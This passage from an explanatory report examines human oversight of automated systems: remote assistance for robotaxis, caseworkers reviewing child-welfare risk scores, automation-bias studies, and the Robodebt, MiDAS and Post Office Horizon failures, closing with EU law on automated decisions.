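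Waymo's assistants wait in a pool for requests from any car rather than watching particular cars for mistakes. An exchange typically lasts seconds, and the assistant then returns to the pool. Most of the time, the car resolves the issue before anyone answers.

This spares the assistants from having to stay alert through uneventful hours, because each request acts as an alarm. But they can help only with faults that the car detects. If a car misinterprets a situation with high confidence, it sends no request, and nobody at the operations centre is watching. Zoox says its staff do monitor its robotaxis, though they too give guidance only when a car requests it.

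The companies differ in what their staff can do beyond giving advice. The table combines their letters with the delays listed in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the car and the assistant.

| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Advise; also move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 3 km/h, a tool used only in training so far | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
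| Zoox | Advise | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest manoeuvres | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Advise | 200 ms |
| Aurora | Advise | Not disclosed |
| Tesla | Advise and change the car's path; as a last resort, drive it at up to 16 km/h | Not disclosed |

According to research cited in the senator's report, a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 4 metres in that time, so a remote driver would be steering by an outdated image. Tesla limits this risk by letting staff take direct control only when the car is stationary.

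Signal delay matters much less when an assistant only advises the car, because the car brakes and steers itself. The total time until an answer arrives matters more, including the wait for a free assistant and the time the assistant takes to read the scene and reply. Waymo puts the average at "a matter of seconds" but gives no figure for the slowest cases. None of the seven companies disclosed how often their cars receive help.

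The safety researcher Philip Koopman disputes the distinction between advising and driving. *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2026) links to an earlier article arguing that all robotaxis have remote drivers. That claim is too strong if it means that remote assistants steer the cars. Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time and provides 400,000 paid trips a week, so even if the assistants never paused, they would have less than two minutes for each trip on average.

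Koopman has a stronger case about who makes the decisions. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey describes an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended, after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The assistant's answer determined what the car did, even though the assistant did not steer it. All the companies say that their cars would reject dangerous advice. This is plausible when the car can detect the danger for itself, as it might with a cyclist. But a car that asks a person to interpret a scene because it is unsure has little basis for rejecting the answer.

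Each request also brings a remote assistant into an unfamiliar scene, with only a few seconds to understand it. Bainbridge's plant operators, by contrast, came in before their shift to prepare. Waymo measures its assistants' performance by both correctness and handling time, and measuring handling time could encourage hasty answers when many cars are waiting.

### How many assistants a fleet needs

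The workload formula gives the minimum number of assistants. Suppose that 1,000 cars are on the road, each sends one request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds of an assistant's time:

*1,000 × 1 × 30 ÷ 3,600 = 8.3 assistants busy on average*

If each car sends ten requests an hour, the same fleet keeps 83 assistants busy. The number of cars is therefore of little use for estimating staffing without the rate of requests.

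Because requests arrive unevenly, a company needs more people than the average workload requires. With eight assistants, the queue in the first example would keep growing. The table shows results for a few more than eight, using a standard queueing formula that assumes requests arrive at random and vary in length around an average of 30 seconds.

| Assistants on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait, including requests answered at once |
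|---|---|---|
| 9 | 76% | 34 s |
| 10 | 49% | 9 s |
| 12 | 18% | 1.4 s |

Twelve assistants should be enough if each car's requests are independent of the others', as the formula assumes. Each assistant would then be idle about 30% of the time. But if something affects the whole city and each moving car needs help ten times an hour, the twelve can answer only 1,440 requests an hour. If cars stop until they get an answer, nearly 800 of the 1,000 would be standing still within 15 minutes, and a new request would soon wait about 35 minutes for an assistant.

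Waymo had more than 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or about 43 for each of its 70 assistants on duty. Waymo does not publish a ratio, and this figure overstates how many cars on the road each assistant covers, because some cars are always charging or parked. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* takes Waymo's numbers as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone, and contrasts Waymo with China, where regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles before loosening the rule.

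That is probably right for an ordinary day. If all 3,000 cars were driving and each request took 30 seconds, 2.8 requests per car per hour would keep all 70 assistants busy. Waymo also says that its cars need help less often per mile than they used to, which lets it expand the fleet faster than the staff. Having fewer assistants per car makes the service more dependent on requests staying rare.

### The San Francisco power cut

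On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of junctions and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally send an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. On one day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions and sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. The delayed answers added to congestion in some places.

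Waymo's account fits what witnesses filmed and is an admission against the company's interest, but it is incomplete. Waymo did not publish how many requests the cars sent, how long the cars waited or how many blocked a road, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 7,000 successful crossings were nearly all of the attempts or only a modest majority.

The backlog shows the limits of the companies' claim that their cars are safe without remote help. Aurora requires that a lorry stay safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway, and the UN's 2026 driving rules require a vehicle to reach a safe state when no user responds. A car that stops in a junction is unlikely to hit anything, but it can hold up an ambulance. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Assistants may then have to move certain cars before others,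 which is difficult if the system treats every car as a separate case.

Waymo responded mainly by reducing the cars' need for help. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and it is now giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This makes more sense than staffing for a rare peak, since a tenfold rise in requests would require roughly ten times the staff within minutes. However, the cars will request confirmation less often, and some of those requests may have prevented mistakes.

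The update also addresses only one kind of citywide emergency. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman says regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Waymo was deploying cars in 15 US cities, and that they kept meeting situations they had no script for. An earthquake could block roads and knock out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, leaving many cars unable to call for the help they need.

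## Whether officials correct wrong automated decisions

Public bodies use software to score people's cases or propose decisions about them, and rely on officials to correct its mistakes. The official sees one case at a time and can accept or override the software's result. This should be easier than a driver's or pilot's job in one respect, because pausing to think won't cause a crash. But other cases are waiting, and a wrong score usually looks just like a right one.

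Most of the field evidence comes from child protection in the United States. Staff there decide whether to investigate a *referral*, a report that someone may be abusing or neglecting a child. Some counties give them a score that predicts what will happen to the child.

### What the official sees and how long they have

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced its scoring tool in August 2016. When a referral reaches the county's hotline, a call worker has the caller's account and can look up hundreds of items in public records, such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history. The tool condenses the records into a score from 1 to 20. One statistical model predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home, and another predicts whether someone will report the family again. The screen shows the highest score that either model gives to any child in the referral.

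Allegheny County's human services department reports that the hotline handles more than 80 decisions a day (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). The investigators who later visit the family judge the case without seeing the score.

In Douglas County, Colorado, small teams of caseworkers discuss each referral. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings of their discussions of 207 referrals. The teams spent 12 minutes on each referral on average, including about 3 on the family's history and 4.5 on the new report. In a larger county in the western United States, teams have an hour for up to four referrals, according to *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026).

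That is enough time to read a file but not to visit the family, so the team has to spot a wrong score from the information it already has. In both counties, the score depends only on past records, while the team also has the new allegation. A child with a fresh injury and no history can therefore get a very low score, and the team can see why it is wrong.

### What an override costs

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG, links the system to pressure on job centres to become more efficient after the financial crisis. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the software scored the answers to 24 questions. It took eight answers from existing records, and an adviser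 entered the rest. Advisers could change the resulting category, but the software recorded the change and they were supposed to type in a justification.

By one count, job centre staff accepted the category the system assigned in 99.4% of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says they struggled to intervene because they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. It adds that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

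The 99.4% figure does not show how many categories were wrong, because nobody had an independent measure of the right ones. It may also leave out some disagreement, because advisers entered 16 of the 24 answers themselves and could have changed an answer instead of overriding a category they disagreed with.

Still, the incentives favoured accepting. An adviser who accepted a category had nothing to write and could blame the software if it was wrong, while overriding it meant doing extra work and putting their own judgement on record. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that research on oversight has concentrated on people's mental limitations and neglected their working conditions. Her study of the Polish system identifies four kinds of influence on caseworkers: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. A manager's ban on overrides, for example, prevents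 even an adviser who has spotted an error from correcting it.

Allegheny County's tool flagged a referral if the model that predicts removal from home gave any child a score of 18 or more. The call worker then needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate, but could investigate any referral without approval. Staff still left about a third of the flagged referrals uninvestigated, so making overrides moderately harder does not stop people from overriding. It may, however, prevent careless overrides, which can do more damage than the software's own errors.

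### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

A fault in the Allegheny tool let researchers test whether call workers follow wrong scores. When the software looked up a family's records, some of its queries wrongly returned zero, so a family with several earlier cases could appear to have none. The fault was unannounced, and the resulting scores looked normal.

Researchers later compared the scores that workers saw with recalculated ones. In the 10,946 referrals where workers had a real choice, the displayed score was exactly right in 22%, too low in 53% and too high in 24%. Most errors were small, and some differences arose because the records had changed since the call.

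*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that, among referrals with displayed scores between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Workers who simply followed the displayed scores would have investigated both groups equally often. The extra investigations also seem to have been justified, because more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

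Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all flagged referrals and 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake, so they overrode wrong flags somewhat more often than flags in general but still followed most of them.

In a later paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) reanalysed the data with a stronger method, comparing referrals that should have had the same score and adjusting for the month, the type of allegation and the individual worker. Their results supported the earlier favourable finding. The tool missed 1,958 referrals that it should have flagged, and workers investigated these about as often as the ones it flagged correctly.

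The reanalysis also suggests that wrong flags misled workers. They investigated wrongly flagged referrals more often than similar ones without a flag, and those investigations led to services less often. There were only 41 such referrals, so this could be chance, but it is consistent with workers going along with the flag to avoid asking a supervisor.

A bigger problem is that the fault probably affected families with long records most, and these families may have been at higher risk than even the corrected score indicated. Workers could therefore have produced much of the same pattern by ignoring the tool completely and judging each call on its merits. However, they did not ignore it completely. After the tool was introduced, they investigated 77% of the referrals that deserved a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the rest, down from 61%.

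The workers' judgement also reduced the racial gap in investigation rates. If the software had chosen the same number of referrals to investigate, the county would have investigated 66% of those involving Black children and 51% of the others, a gap of 15 percentage points. With workers deciding, it investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers did well because they could still hear the call and read the original records, which correctly showed the information missing from the score. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. Workers who have always had a score might check the records less thoroughly, but the study could not test this. Workers may also have corrected individual cases without noticing the fault that caused the errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have found the fault if the tool had displayed the data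 it was using.

### Scores that officials explain away

The Douglas County recordings come from a randomised trial in which only some teams could see the score. Those teams discussed each referral and reached a view before opening the score, then made their final decision. Eiermann and colleagues found only two referrals in which a score changed the decision. Both times, the team had planned not to investigate but changed its mind after seeing a high score, 16 in one case and 20 in the other.

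The caseworkers questioned a score only when it differed from their own judgment, and then they usually looked for what was wrong with the tool. They said that it gave too much weight to old events or to alcohol, or that it did not account for help the family was already getting. One team kept its decision not to investigate despite a score of 19, because the earlier concerns were "from the past". Teams found scores in the middle of the range useless.

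Some of these explanations were good, since the tool did not take the new report into account. But a team that can always find a reason to dismiss the score will ignore it whether it is right or wrong, and so gains little from having it. If the team and the software are both wrong in the same direction, their agreement makes everyone more confident in the mistaken judgment.

The recordings do not show whether the team or the score was right when they disagreed. They also come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers would study the recordings.

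Haim and Vaithianathan found somewhat larger effects in the western county, where a technical limitation let only morning teams see the score. Their data covered about 130,000 child-referral pairs. Teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk referrals and sent more cases to a less intrusive assessment, but the effects were modest and faded over time.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper describes its method as a comparison of how morning and afternoon decisions changed when the tool arrived. According to its limitations section, this comparison was impossible because the timestamps were too unreliable to separate mornings from afternoons for the whole period. After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, even though the average risk was the same, so the two groups may have differed for other reasons. Vaithianathan also works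 at the research centre that helped develop Douglas County's tool.

The tool in the paper shows high risk in orange and very high risk in red. Referrals just above the boundary between the two led to an investigation more often than those just below it, although their predicted risk was nearly identical. Staff may have reacted partly to the colour, but the difference may also be a coincidence, because most of the other boundaries had no effect and one had the opposite effect.

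Two randomised trials of risk scores in child welfare had more favourable results. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) evaluated 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Fewer reports of maltreatment followed. In a field experiment reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), child injuries fell by more than a fifth when workers had access to a score. The workers seem to have examined other information more carefully, and they did better with the score than the software would have alone.

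These trials measure the total benefit of giving officials a score. They do not isolate the cases in which the score was wrong, so they cannot show how many errors the officials caught.

### Errors that look like correct answers

Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* summarises an experiment with a much worse result. In 2021, Sele and Chugunova had 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, predict how well other people had done in a maths test. The students read a short profile of each person and could get an estimate from either a statistical model or another human. The two sources gave nearly identical estimates. Some students had to accept the estimate they received, while others could adjust it.

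The students who could adjust the estimates were less likely to change estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did, they tended to change them by less. Overall, their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They also felt more confident in their predictions than students who could not change anything.

The students left the worst errors alone, but they had no good way of recognising them. Suppose a profile describes someone with poor school grades, and the model predicts that they scored better than 30% of test takers. If they actually scored better than 85%, the estimate is 55 percentile points too low, but it fits the profile, so a sensible reader would leave it alone.

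By contrast, if the software wrongly counts a family's earlier cases as zero, a hotline worker can open the records and see five. The larger the error, the more evidence there is against the score. Being able to check the records probably explains most of the difference between the two studies. The hotline workers also had experience of the task, whereas the students were predicting strangers' test results for an experiment.

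Expertise alone does not protect people from wrong suggestions. The EDPS describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience. They and the software were using the same images, and an image that misleads one may well mislead the other. A reviewer's information is most useful when it comes from a source the software didn't use, such as a phone call or a visit.

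Explaining the software's reasoning does not necessarily help either. In another study that the EDPS cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short texts. They chose less accurately when they received a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. A clear explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, unless the explanation reveals something the reader can check.

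### Twelve assumptions that can fail

The EDPS lists twelve common assumptions about human oversight of automated decisions that it considers flawed. The table summarises each assumption and why it can fail.

| Assumption | Why it can fail |
|---|---|
| The system will only meet conditions its designers expected | Real cases can fall outside them |
| The system will pass unusual cases to a person | It may not recognise that a case is unusual |
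| Automation does not influence human judgement | A suggestion shapes how the official sees the case |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | The person may accept results just because a computer produced them |
| Officials have the authority to decide | They may fear the consequences of an override or feel unqualified |
| People and machines work better together | They can combine human slowness and bias with the machine's inflexibility |
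| Officials have suitable means to override | The screens may be poor, or managers may discourage it |
| Explanations improve oversight | They can create false confidence |
| Oversight makes up for a poor system | Errors can be subtle, and the organisation may neglect testing |
| Officials know what to do | They may have no guidance on when to intervene |
| Officials are able to do it | They may be overloaded or unprepared |
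| Officials want to reduce the risk | Their targets may reward speed instead |

Several assumptions about human oversight can fail at once. In the Basque Country, judges use a tool that scores the risk of serious violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret the scores and were unsure how to use them, and some followed the recommendations without question. An untrained judge may also feel unqualified to contradict a score, yet the judge's formal authority makes the decision look human.

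The list is a useful set of warnings, but it does not measure how often each assumption fails. Its examples are mostly well-known failures, and the child-protection trials are evidence that people and software sometimes work better together. The most important item is probably the assumption that oversight makes up for a poor system, because it can lead an organisation to use software it would otherwise have rejected.

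### When review removes more errors than it adds

A reviewer who catches most of the software's errors can still make the results worse. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong decisions (12), leaving 8, but also mistakenly changes 5% of the 980 right ones (49). After the review, 57 decisions are wrong, nearly three times as many as before.

Review reduces the number of errors only if

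*share of wrong decisions corrected × number wrong > share of right decisions spoiled × number right*

A reviewer who corrects 60% of 20 wrong decisions fixes 12 of them. The review does more harm than good if the reviewer also changes more than 12 of the 980 right decisions, or 1.2%, to wrong ones. The result also depends heavily on how accurate the software is. The next table shows the results for the same reviewer with different software.

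| Wrong before review, out of 1,000 | Corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 49 | 57 |
| 77 | 46 | 46 | 77 |
| 200 | 120 | 40 | 120 |

This reviewer corrects as many errors as they introduce when the software gets about 1 decision in 13 wrong. If the software is more accurate than that, the reviewer introduces more errors than they correct, and the difference grows as the software improves.

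A review that increases the number of errors can still be worthwhile if it corrects serious ones, such as wrongly stopped benefits, and introduces minor ones, such as small overpayments. In the first example, each error the reviewer corrects would have to be more than about four times as harmful as each one they introduce (49 ÷ 12 = 4.1).

Telling the reviewer to override less often would prevent most of the damage but achieve little else. In signal detection terms, this reviewer has a sensitivity of about 1.9. With the best possible criterion, they would correct about 3 of the 20 wrong decisions and spoil 1 right one, leaving 18 or 19 errors. A reviewer with twice the sensitivity could leave fewer than 6. Greater sensitivity requires better evidence or more skill in reading it.

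Reviewing 1,000 cases at 12 minutes each, as in Douglas County, would also take 200 hours, or almost 17 hours for each of the 12 corrections. It makes more sense to concentrate on doubtful cases. If an organisation could pick out 100 decisions that contained 15 of the 20 errors, the same reviewer would correct 9 errors and introduce about 4. That would leave 15 errors instead of 57 and take 20 hours.

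Doubtful cases are hard to identify. Software can refer cases to officials when its confidence is low, and claimants can object to decisions they think are wrong. But in Allegheny County, the faulty scores looked like any others, and selecting cases by the software's confidence could easily have missed them.

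## Administrative systems that went uncorrected for years

Correcting a faulty rule in an automated system requires someone to change the rule or switch the system off, because overriding single decisions leaves the rule in place. Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's unemployment-fraud software and the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system all ran for years with faults that people had reported. There was plenty of time to correct them, but the people who saw the wrong results had no power to stop the systems, and those in charge ignored, disbelieved or sometimes concealed the reports.

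### How averaging produced false debts

In Australia, benefit recipients who work report their earnings, and the more they earn in a fortnight, the less benefit they receive for that fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which made the payments, could check these reports against tax records, but employers often gave the tax office only one figure for the whole year.

The department used to treat a mismatch as a reason to look further. Compliance officers picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for detailed pay records. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), an extract from the public inquiry's report, describes how from 2015 the department instead divided the tax figure evenly among the fortnights it covered and treated the result as the person's real income unless the person proved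 otherwise. Officers had used averages before, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that the figure was right.

A hypothetical casual worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. While out of work, she correctly reports no income and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. Under simplified rules, recipients can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. Her annual pay is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, which averages $1,000 over the year's 26 fortnights.

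| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight without work | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due for that fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit due for all 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |

She received $6,500, so the software calculates an overpayment of $5,850. The department also added a 10% penalty to such debts, which brings the demand to $6,435, although she owes nothing.

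Income averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people often claim benefits because their pay is irregular. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford notes that Australia had amended its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work. The department should therefore have expected irregular earnings.

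The department also had test results from 2014, when it compared averaged debts with ones that staff had worked out by hand. Just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of the differences may have been small, but a method that gets the amount wrong so often is no basis for demanding money.

### Recipients had to find the error themselves

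Under Robodebt, the department removed compliance officers from most cases and left recipients to catch the mistakes. Recipients were in effect doing the operator's job, and they could fail at any step.

Many people never noticed there was a problem because the department wrote to old addresses and to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. In its 2015 pilots, about 60% of people did not respond. Those who did respond had trouble finding the fault because the debt notices did not explain the calculation. Some logged on and correctly confirmed the annual figure, without knowing that the software would then average it and bill them.

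To prove the figure wrong, people could need payslips from five years earlier, but the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had closed. The department had deliberately left the compliance division's phone number out of its letters so that people would respond online.

From September 2016, Australia's Department of Human Services sent 20,000 Robodebt letters a week. Its officers had once reviewed that many files in a year. By late January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

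### What staff, lawyers and tribunals said

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, saw from the files that the process did not collect the information needed to calculate a debt. She told her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016, then her directors, and in January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department. The Canberra Times reports that she warned the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people. The scheme was still running when she retired that July.

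Taylor's warning was one of many. The table lists others from the Attorney-General's Department's summary. The Department of Social Services, in the first row, was responsible for the law on benefits.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services lawyers advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law | Human Services takes averaging out of the description that goes to Cabinet |
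| 2015 | Most people in the pilots do not respond | Officials draft a brief for the department's head, but it goes no further |
| December 2016 | Welfare groups and the press report false debts | Ministers defend the scheme and order improvements to the process |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member rules that averaging cannot prove a debt | The department does not appeal and continues averaging |
| Mid-2017 | The consultancy PwC nearly finishes a critical report | The department never takes delivery of it |
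| August 2018 | An outside law firm sends draft advice on whether averaging is lawful | Social Services pays the bill and leaves the advice in draft |

Terry Carney, a law professor and member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, made the tribunal ruling. He had asked the department to address the legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written reply did not consider whether averaging was lawful. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, counts 431 first-level tribunal decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the use of averaging, and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances.

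The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so one recipient's win could not help the next, but the department's lawyers did see the decisions. In May 2018, one recommendation against a further challenge included a warning that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a federal judge's later statement that the government could have avoided much of the hardship by heeding these decisions or appealing them to a court.

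Robodebt raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. If each of the tribunal's 431 decisions helped one person, the tribunal helped about one in a thousand of those people.

### How Robodebt ended

The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government departments, had a good chance to stop the scheme in early 2017. The Royal Commission found that Social Services first withheld the 2014 legal advice from him, then sent it with the false explanation that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. The Ombudsman's report that April accepted the scheme as lawful, and both departments used the report to answer critics.

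In 2017, the minister also put a person back into the process by requiring a manual step before the system averaged anyone's income. This did not correct the rule, and averaging still contributed to roughly 52% to 66% of debts over the next three financial years. The Royal Commission accepted that he partly wanted to improve the system, but found that he also wanted to repair its public image.

Court cases eventually forced the government to act. In February 2019, Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt, and Deanna Amato did the same in June. The government tried to keep the court from ruling on averaging in either case, but Masterton's case led it to consult its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, who told it in September that averaging did not comply with the law. In November, the government announced that it would stop relying on averages alone, almost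 five years after its own lawyers had raised the problem. The scheme had cost about $565 million more than it saved.

Deception explains part of the delay. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled Social Services in 2015 and that another had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct. SBS reports that a separate inquiry found that two former department heads and ten other public servants had breached the code of conduct. But many warnings were missed for more ordinary reasons: lawyers left advice in draft, staff treated each tribunal defeat as a single case, and officials were afraid to bring bad news to their superiors.

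### MiDAS: fraud findings without a reviewer

In 2013, Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide who qualified for unemployment benefits and who had obtained them by fraud. The state was short of money after the 2008 crisis, and its unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024).

Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a legal aid project for claimants, told Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS had taken over work from human adjudicators. For almost two years, nobody actively checked the system's fraud findings. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes a fault in how the system imported data, which often led it to accuse people without all the information it needed. A reviewer would probably have had to telephone the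 claimant or the employer to find what was missing.

As in Australia, the accused had to find the error. They had 30 days to contest a finding. After that, the state could take up to four times the disputed amount from their wages or tax refunds. The state's auditor found that many had never received a notice and that only 8% of the fraud findings were upheld on appeal, according to Michigan Public (2016).

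People who appeal are probably more likely to be innocent than those who don't, so the appeals alone do not give the system's error rate. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state also found a high error rate when it reviewed some of the 53,633 fraud findings made from late 2013 to mid-2015, with 93% of those it examined being wrong. If that rate held for all of them, about 50,000 findings were false. However, the reviewed cases may not have been typical, and published counts of the people affected are lower, from at least 20,000 to about 40,000. Even if only 20,000 people had one false finding each, more than a third of the findings were wrong.

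The agency could have seen this early, because fraud findings rose sharply after the launch and it was losing almost every appeal. In autumn 2015, after months of press reports and complaints from lawyers, the agency said employees would start double-checking the results, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The state agreed to broader reforms in 2017 and settled a class action for $20 million in 2022.

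Gray, the early critic, later ran the agency. Bridge Michigan reports that an audit found the agency removed fraud controls from MiDAS during the pandemic, while he was director. The agency's errors thus shifted from false accusations towards missed fraud.

### Horizon: shortfalls that branches could not investigate

Subpostmasters run most British post office branches as independent businesses, and their contracts made them responsible for missing money. From 1999, the Post Office gave them Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, which recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash each branch should have. If the till held less, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to make up the difference.

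Suppose a branch receives £4,000 in cash and the software records the delivery twice. The branch now appears to be £4,000 short. The subpostmaster can recount the cash, but this will only confirm the apparent shortfall, because the error is in the record. To find the error, they would need detailed transaction data and a list of known software errors, both of which the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled.

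Subpostmasters had neither the knowledge nor the power that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight, but they bore all the blame. The Post Office Horizon Inquiry (2025) describes people who had to repay small sums and others who went to prison for money that had never gone missing. Courts wrongly convicted about 1,000 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, which defendants could rarely get.

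The Post Office could see every subpostmaster's unexplained shortfalls, while each subpostmaster saw only their own. About 60 convictions a year among people it had chosen to run its branches should have made it suspect the Horizon software. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”* reports that the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless maintained that the system was accurate. Its present chair, Nigel Railton, accepted in a Post Office (2025) statement that it had not listened to postmasters.

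More than 500 subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates, broke the deadlock by suing the Post Office together. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. Parliament passed a law in 2024 that quashed most of the remaining convictions. Railton reports in *We apologise unreservedly* that the Post Office and the government have since paid more than £1.2 billion to 9,100 people.

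It is still not settled who knew what and when. Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, wrote in July that the five remaining volumes of the Post Office Inquiry's report were still some months from completion. Police are waiting for them before recommending any charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

### What European law requires

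Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and laws that authorise the automation and include safeguards. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

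The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an organisation could employ someone to approve whatever the computer proposes. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, the applicant could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the lender did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA would not have counted as the decision-maker.

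In March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on meaningful human intervention for public comment. Under the draft, a reviewer must be able to influence the result, which takes authority, knowledge and enough time. The draft also covers the design of the software, the working process and the organisation's responsibility, so an employer cannot meet the standard just by naming a reviewer.

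Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets design requirements for high-risk AI, including systems that authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits. The person overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. The EU has postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

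The AI Act would probably not have covered Robodebt, because its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written by people, such as Robodebt's division of a year's pay by 26. Horizon's bookkeeping would probably fall outside the Act for the same reason. Article 22 of the GDPR does not depend on how sophisticated the software is, so it fits MiDAS and the first version of Robodebt much better. Once Robodebt included a manual step, the department could have argued that its decisions were no longer solely automated. The SCHUFA ruling would weaken that argument, although it concerned two separate companies. Article 22 would have helped subpostmasters least, because investigators and courts made the decisions that ruined them.

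### Green's case against relying on reviewers

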